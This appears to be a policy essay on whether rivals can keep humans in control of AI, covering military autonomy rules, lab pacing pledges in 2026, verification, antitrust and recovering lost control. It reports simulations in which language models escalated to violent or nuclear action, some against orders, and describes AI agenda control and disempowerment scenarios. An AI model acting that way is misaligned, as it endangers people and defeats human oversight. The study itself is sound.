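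In a crisis, human hesitation can be more valuable than a fast response. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. Four days later, a Soviet crew shot one down without permission from Moscow. Kennedy decided not to retaliate, and he and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next day. A machine following the agreed plan would have bombed Soviet soldiers while the two leaders were still negotiating.

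It is unclear whether AI would show such restraint. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2024 in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 models found that some used nuclear weapons against orders. These models are now old, and no real country was at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would escalate, but they give a government reason to test a system before trusting it in a crisis.

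Automating can therefore leave both states worse off. If both understand this, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to keep people in control as long as the other does. But if one side expects a decisive advantage from moving first, the danger of escalation may not deter it from automating.

### What governments have decided

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and had its latest known update in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. The 2023 version also exempts some defensive weapons from an extra review by senior officials. These include operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks.

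In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days. He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), so the update was due on 3 September. Fakti.bg's report on UN talks that month still cited the 2023 version.

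Trump justified faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But he also required AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action. This requirement allows people to move from approving a system's actions (in the loop) to supervising the system and intervening when needed (on the loop), but it rules out a system that nobody can correct.

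The reorganisation of the armed forces has moved quickly too. In autumn 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, proposed a separate command for autonomous warfare. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Hegseth wants a path to the command by October 2027, and the Army plans to introduce autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats faster, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the officials in charge of the project set nearer deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed it. An autonomous boat that delivers food makes no decision to kill, so the size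 of this programme is a poor measure of how much control people will give up.

Anthropic tried to set its own limit on such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, so the dispute was mainly about what the AI might do later and who would decide. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and a US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET.

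In NSPM-11, Trump then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Selection among suppliers can therefore be much faster than selection among states, because one customer can drop a cautious firm for a less cautious one without any state losing a war. Here the government was also trying to gain control over AI, at the expense of the firm that made it.

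Many other governments want an international rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them belong to the Convention, a majority of its 128 members, but it works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

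That month, government experts agreed on a non-binding text that the United States and Russia had weakened. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but it dropped references to predictability and reliability and, according to Fakti.bg, a requirement that a person check certain targets identified by AI before an attack. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the United States wanted flexibility about human judgment and that both countries preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

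When the Convention's members met in Geneva in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts may recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains. This goes further than their previous mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but no state has yet had to give up a weapon.

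A government that removes human control only because its rivals do should want a rule that binds them all, as the Staffordshire potters did. The American and Russian position has two plausible explanations. The two countries may expect others to cheat, since an inspector can count missiles but a software update could remove a drone's need for human permission. Or they may want the weapons whatever their rivals do. They objected to a human check even in a non-binding text, which suggests that distrust is not the whole explanation, though they may have feared that the text would later become law.

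Ukraine has a better claim to be acting under compulsion than either of them. It is fighting a larger country that has tried to conquer it, and it depends heavily on drones. Yet it was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian. This carried little risk for Ukraine, because Russia could block any rule that would have restricted it.

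## Whether rivals can agree to keep humans in control

Two lenders might keep a promise to retain their loan officers if they expect to compete for years. Either could win borrowers this month by breaking it, but the other would soon break it too. Economists use this reasoning to explain how firms can keep prices high without a contract. The same reasoning applies to AI companies or states that want to jointly maintain human oversight.

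### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose *n* equal rivals share a gain of *G* in every period as long as they all keep their agreement, so each gets *G*/*n*. A rival that cheats takes the whole of *G* once, before the others notice. They then abandon the agreement, and nobody gains from it again. Let δ be the weight each rival puts on the next period, so that a dollar due then is worth δ dollars now. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth (*G*/*n*)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth *G*. Keeping it therefore pays if

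δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For an agreement to hold, two rivals must each give future gains a weight of at least 0.5, five rivals at least 0.8 and twenty at least 0.95. Each rival's share shrinks as the number of rivals grows, which makes taking everything once more tempting.

A period here is the time it takes the others to notice that a rival has cheated. Suppose rivals discount the future continuously at 50 percent a year, a high rate that allows for the chance that AI soon makes the agreement irrelevant. If cheating takes a year to detect, the weight on the next period is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which is enough to sustain an agreement between two rivals but not among three. If it takes three months, the weight is 0.88, which is enough for five.

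| Equal rivals | Weight they need | Longest delay before they notice cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | About 17 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | About 10 months |
| 5 | 0.8 | About 5 months |
| 8 | 0.875 | About 3 months |
| 20 | 0.95 | 37 days |

The formula fails if a single win can be permanent. Let *w* be the chance that a cheat gets far enough ahead to keep the whole gain for ever. Cheating is then worth *G* × (1 + *w*δ/(1 − δ)). If cheating takes three months to detect, two rivals can keep their agreement only if *w* is below 43 percent, and five only if it is below about 9 percent. If *w* is 100 percent, no agreement of this kind can hold.

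Rivals are also rarely equal. A rival with a share *s* of the gain needs a weight of at least 1 − *s*, so a company with 5 percent of the market needs at least 0.95, the same as one of twenty equal rivals. But a rival that cheats seldom takes the whole gain. If one of five equal rivals could take only half of it before the others noticed, the weight they need would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

Even when the condition holds, rivals may fail to cooperate. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people run imaginary firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Some pairs held back output to keep prices up. Groups of three mostly produced what theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five competed at least that hard. Impatience can't have been the cause, since the rounds were only minutes apart.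 In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann found that letting firms talk raised profits in groups of every size, and helped medium-sized groups most.

### Who would have to agree

Few companies develop the most capable AI. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to 12 months.

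In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson concludes that coordination looks easy because a few companies and states are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI could help everyone reach agreement. But he also describes a less favorable scenario, with about 20 leading companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting models for particular customers. Twenty equal companies would have only 37 days to notice cheating.

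Followers add to the number of developers who would have to agree. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models were four months behind the best ones. If the leaders stopped improving their models for six months and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the followers would be ahead before the pause ended. But the followers might slow down too, because developers can train a weaker model on a better one's answers, and the leaders would have stopped supplying better models.

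Agreeing on how to use AI is much harder. The United States has roughly 4,000 banks, and each can decide how closely to oversee its software. If the banks were all equal, an informal agreement to keep loan officers would hold only if they noticed cheating within about four hours. Such an agreement is therefore hopeless, and the banks would need a law, as the mill owners did before the Factory Acts.

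AI developers could require some human control themselves, rather than leaving it all to lawmakers, by building human approval into their products. For instance, a handful of companies could agree that their systems will not release a large payment until a person confirms it. But a bank could switch to an open-weight model and remove any such restriction from it. And if the developers agreed only to develop AI more slowly, every bank could still replace its officers with existing systems.

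The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the claim that markets will force people to hand control to AI. In *All Watched Over*, published on Windows on Theory, he argues that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and autonomy. Legislators can make that choice for every bank at once, but a bank that gives up efficiency on its own may still lose its borrowers, and Barak doesn't explain how it would avoid that.

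### What rivals agreed to in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from technology, called on AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would pause too.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating more and more of its AI development to AI. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without people. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It would not pause alone, because that "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world time to deliberate. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way, cooperating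 only if the others will. But nobody had a way to verify a pause, so this conditional offer did not yet commit Anthropic to anything.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically drop out of the race alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. Because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, a company could endorse the letter without slowing down.

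Some companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face, and a longer delay to the company's largest planned training run, which it resumed on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

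Both companies stopped without waiting for a rival to do the same, which is evidence against the idea that a leading laboratory can never stop while it has competitors. But both had recently had incidents of their own, and another would have hurt the company responsible. They would have less reason to stop for a danger that fell mostly on other people.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

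Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

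Two weeks later the American and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither mentions any limits. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their talks includes this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI).

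On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

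Anthropic went further on 30 November, saying it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new leading model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What it commits anyone to | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing | Nobody |
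| Summer pauses | Nothing beyond each company's own decision | The company itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outsiders | Nobody, though evaluators can report breaches |
| US–China dialogue | More talks and an incident channel | Neither government |
| White House accord | Six companies monitor and audit their own models | Nobody |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | Anthropic waits | Anthropic |

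None of these measures requires a company to slow down if its rivals do, or requires companies that use AI to keep a person in charge of it. The participants also give up little. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic had released new models earlier in November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day he announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so his announcement may not explain the rise. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

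Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits his account. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Admitting evaluators is also easier to copy than delaying, since a company can do it and keep working at full speed.

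### Checking on a rival

Arms-control inspectors can usually measure what they are looking for. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who recount this case, argue that no comparable measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and that methods for examining the inside of a model are too immature to persuade every expert.

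Negotiators have sometimes banned only what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the same problem for a limit on recursive self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering questions about recipes when seen from outside.

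Evaluators working inside a company could see the difference. If they noticed cheating within two weeks, the weight on the next period would be 0.98, high enough to sustain an agreement among about 50 equal rivals. Evaluators would therefore help far more than another round of promises, provided they could see everything that matters and tell the other companies what they found.

Outsiders cannot yet fully check what the laboratories are doing. According to thezvi, the laboratories have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

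The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

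OpenAI has suggested a measure that might need less access. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predicted text as their training improved over the years, and asked other companies to do the same. Rivals could then agree to limit how fast the numbers improve. But each company would report its own numbers, and could cheat by leaving out its best model.

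Inspections help only rivals who want to keep the agreement. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. In the first, both players want to pause whatever happens. In the second, both want to race. In the third, both prefer to pause but each fears pausing alone, and inspections could remove that fear. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to catch up. In the model, this last case ends when the follower raises its estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, not when its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, the new incident channel could do more to change China's behaviour than American export controls, because it could give Chinese officials evidence of the danger.

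Trump's view of the race leaves less room for an agreement. When he signed the accord, he said "You're going to have a winner and a loser," and that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this treats *w* as close to 100 percent, and would have to detect cheating before the cheating had any effect. Even if the belief is wrong, the government will base its decisions on it.

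Inspectors who checked how firms use AI would also have to tell real reviews from rubber stamps.

### When the law forbids agreement

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output without asking why the firms made them. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing products, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it the same way.

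An agreement between rivals may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then stop work on similar ones. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact between the companies is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who decides when to stop, are easier to defend than a pact but still risky. The features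 that would make companies keep to a pause, such as a commitment, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also what a prosecutor would use to prove an illegal agreement.

A company that lost such a case could owe the plaintiffs three times their losses, and fear of this may stop companies from cooperating even in ways a court would have allowed. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The law firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable. That would be lawful largely because the companies would not be promising to slow down.

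A law requiring every company to stop at the same point would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Amodei also suggests that the government could mediate or waive the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws can take time to pass.

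Critics think competition law is working as it should. The American Conservative argues that rules on pacing would burden newcomers more than Anthropic and would create a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. Rules that kept newcomers out would leave fewer companies to coordinate, which would make both safety agreements and price-fixing agreements easier to keep. Felstead accepts this danger and wants a narrow exemption from competition law, with conditions to prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

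### Technologies that people have declined to pursue

People have often held back from useful technologies. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists human cloning, genetic modification of people, nuclear power, geoengineering and much medical research as examples. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Grace points out that most countries have avoided genetically modifying people without any treaty, although doing so might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

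These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but most of them put little pressure on rivals. A country that genetically modified its babies would wait about 25 years for more capable workers, whereas a lender that dismisses its loan officers saves money the same month. Even at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit 25 years away is worth only about 30 percent of its eventual size.

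Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because a country that gives it up has to pay for other energy straight away. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 without an agreement, while France and China kept theirs. It could do so because no rival could take advantage of the cost to do it serious harm.

Biological weapons are one test of whether enemies can restrain themselves. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such cheating when one side thinks it has much to gain. But American officials suspected the Soviets for years and did not restart their own programme, since they had nuclear weapons and saw little further advantage in biological ones.

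## Whether lost control can be recovered

Rivals who failed to keep people in control might still take control back once they regretted losing it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily losing control does not meet this definition. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a collapsed society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. Anyone who calls a loss of control permanent therefore has to explain what would stop people from reversing it.

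### What "irreversible" can mean

Some changes are too costly for one actor to reverse alone. A lender that rehired its loan officers would lose borrowers to rivals that didn't, but none would fall behind if every lender rehired at once.

American railways once had a similar problem with gauge, the distance between the rails. Jedlička uses gauges as an example of how early choices become hard to undo, and notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible ones before the Civil War. A southern railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so the southern companies agreed to change on the same date. In about two days in 1886, their workers moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track.

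Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar trap inside public institutions. Once an agency has lost most of its experts, rebuilding its expertise would take money that it could spend on better-performing AI, so a rational agency does not rebuild. Sahoo calls recovery "structurally infeasible" but grants that the agency could rebuild in theory. If so, the obstacle is the agency's budget, which a legislature can change. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards, but these dates rest on the model's assumptions, not on data from real agencies.

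People who gain from automation can also stop others from reversing it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of AI entrepreneurs, their employees and their suppliers, who all need the industry to keep growing and have the money to defend it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, adds in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that if AI systems were in control, they would have to decide to give power back. Entrenched groups sometimes lose, as Britain's mill owners did over the ten-hour day, but the mill owners needed their opponents' labour, and those who profit from automation may not.

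Finally, reversal may be physically impossible. Suppose AI systems schedule a city's food deliveries, the shops hold enough food for three days, and people would need three weeks to organise deliveries themselves. Nobody could switch the systems off without causing hunger, however skilled and united people were. Systems that depend on one another make this worse. For instance, engineers need telephones to restart a failed power grid, and telephone networks need power. Grid operators prepare for this by keeping some power stations that can start without outside electricity. A city could likewise store more food, or replace its delivery system one district at a time. Such dependence rules out a sudden stop more often than a gradual one. Publishing an AI model's weights is harder to undo, because nobody can recall every copy, although a government can still forbid companies to use them.

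### Losing the skill to take over

Lenders might also agree to rehire their loan officers and find nobody left who can judge a loan. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how such skills are lost in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automatic industrial plants. An experienced operator can adjust a process smoothly in a few steps, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only watches may have lost this ability by the time the automatic system fails and they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than the routine work required. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise automatic plants had learned by running them by hand, which their successors would not have done.

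*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known medical evidence, a Polish study of colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study followed 19 doctors whose hospitals introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that they performed without AI. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent after they had begun using it for other patients. The doctors were experienced, and the researchers, quoted by The Hospitalist, said that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

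AI may not have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp at least five millimetres across in 29.7 percent of patients before they used AI and in 30.0 percent after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 percent. Given the margin of error, their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 percent, slightly less than the 27 percent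 drop in Poland.

The studies counted different kinds of growth, so this comparison is rough. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they used it, which may mean that they never relied on it much. They used it for only months. Doctors who trained with AI from their first day and used it for twenty years might lose far more skill, or never acquire it.

A profession can also lose a skill through retirement, even if every member keeps it. Suppose a lender employs 125 loan officers, stops recruiting, and loses 10 percent of its remaining officers each year. After 24 years it has ten. If each officer could train one newcomer a year, and newcomers could start training others after a year, the lender would have 125 officers again within four years. If it waited until the last officer had left, it would have to work out how to do the job from old records or learn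 it from the AI.

Keeping a few people in practice is cheap. If ten officers each judged ten loans a day without AI, each would spend an hour on it, and at $4 a loan the lender would pay $400 a day. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends such regular practice and compares it to pilots having to fly without autopilot. So small an expense is unlikely to put a lender at a competitive disadvantage, so a lender that let the skill disappear would have done so more from carelessness than from competitive pressure.

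But individuals may not want to keep learning. In a model by Acemoglu et al. (2026), people's own learning sustains a stock of general knowledge that everyone draws on. Accurate AI advice improves their decisions now but gives them less reason to learn. If people readily cut back on learning and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes and does not return. Past some point, more accurate AI leaves people worse off. Better ways of sharing what people know make the collapse less likely. The model shows that such a collapse could happen, but not how close any profession is to it.

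### Decisions that authorities took back

Regulators, courts and governments have several times reined in automated decisions that went wrong. But in the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall. It paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Five weeks later, the SEC approved automatic five-minute pauses for large individual stocks. In November 2010 it required brokers to check orders against automatic limits, the rule that Knight Capital later broke. From 2013, exchanges also blocked trades outside a moving band of prices, and in 2014 the SEC adopted rules on how exchanges must test and back up their systems. On one day in August 2015, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. These protections have lasted,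 but none of them requires a person to approve a trade.

The remedy for Boeing's 737 MAX gave more control back to people. The aircraft's MCAS software could repeatedly push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls, and pilots had to practise for its failure in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each finished MAX as fit to fly, which it had delegated to the company. In September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing.

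In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise never carried passengers without a human driver again, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. But Waymo, its main competitor, kept its permits and expanded, so removing Cruise did not return the driving to people.

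In 2016, the Australian government rolled out Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money from people who had claimed welfare benefits. It took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they rightly claimed benefits. Officials had previously looked into discrepancies between tax records and the income people reported, but the scheme left people to disprove the debt themselves.

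A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019. It wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and later repaid or cancelled the debts. But in 2025 Australia's ombudsman found that a different automated system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly 1,000 jobseekers, even though Parliament had by then required officials to consider each person's circumstances.

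In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, people took part in the decisions from the start. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for risk, and foreign nationality raised a family's score. Officials examined the riskiest cases but couldn't see why the program had picked them. The courts then interpreted the law as letting the authority reclaim a family's entire benefit over a small error. They abandoned this interpretation in October 2019, and Parliament later allowed officials to make exceptions for hardship. These changes restored discretion to people who already had a formal role but had used it badly. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and officials were still assessing claims for compensation in 2025.

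### When AI also does the regulator's work

In all these cases, someone could see the harm, trace it to a particular system or practice, and understand the work well enough to change it. Someone also had authority over everyone involved. The SEC could bind every broker, and the FAA could ground every MAX in the United States. The welfare agencies had no competitors, so they would not have lost business by stopping.

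Authorities acted fastest on harm that everyone could see. California acted 22 days after an accident in the street, and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX four and a half months after its first crash. Australia took about three years, and the Netherlands about six, to stop harm that reached families one at a time. Wider use of AI would not hide a plane crash, but it might hide less visible harm if AI also answered the complaints. AI might equally detect the same error in thousands of debts before any official did.

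The harm would be harder to trace if it arose from many companies' AI systems interacting, but authorities don't always need to identify a single culprit to act. Trading programs from many firms contributed to the flash crash, and the SEC responded by limiting all of them.

Human expertise is more likely to run out. The FAA had left much of the MAX's safety analysis to Boeing employees, and FAA specialists did not fully understand MCAS before the crashes. According to the World Economic Forum's essay, the EU's AI Office must also draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. If AI did most of the work at both a regulator and the companies it oversees, the regulator might have no independent person to ask.

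Its authority could then exist in name only. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A group is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive group is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how decisive groups are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether people or AIs belong to them.

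Suppose a regulator's committee of three decides by majority whether to suspend a company's AI.

| Committee | Minimal decisive groups |
|---|---|
| Three people | Any two people |
| Two people and one AI | The two people, or either person with the AI |
| One person and two AIs | The two AIs, or the person with either AI |

On a three-member committee, two people can outvote one AI, but if a second AI replaces one of them, the remaining person can neither act alone nor stop the AIs when they agree. People can also lose influence while holding all three seats. If an AI chooses which incidents reach them, they won't suspend a system they haven't heard about. Boudreaux told RAND that this "agenda control" would be "practically invisible".

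Moon and Boudreaux treat the model's end state, in which a single minimal group decides everything, as the point of irreversibility. But power this concentrated need not be permanent. A minister who can dismiss the committee and appoint three people in its place can end the AIs' majority. The end state is much closer to permanent if "everything" includes who appoints the committee and who can replace the minister.

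Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A regulator could have its staff investigate a random sample of incidents without AI. The staff would keep their skills and discover what the AI had been leaving out.

### Whether people would resist in time

Such repairs could still fail if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, each loss of influence leads to further losses elsewhere in society. Jedlička objects that their scenario leaves out opposition, and thinks people who lose jobs or autonomy would organise against AI. Their resistance would act as negative feedback, slowing the loss of influence.

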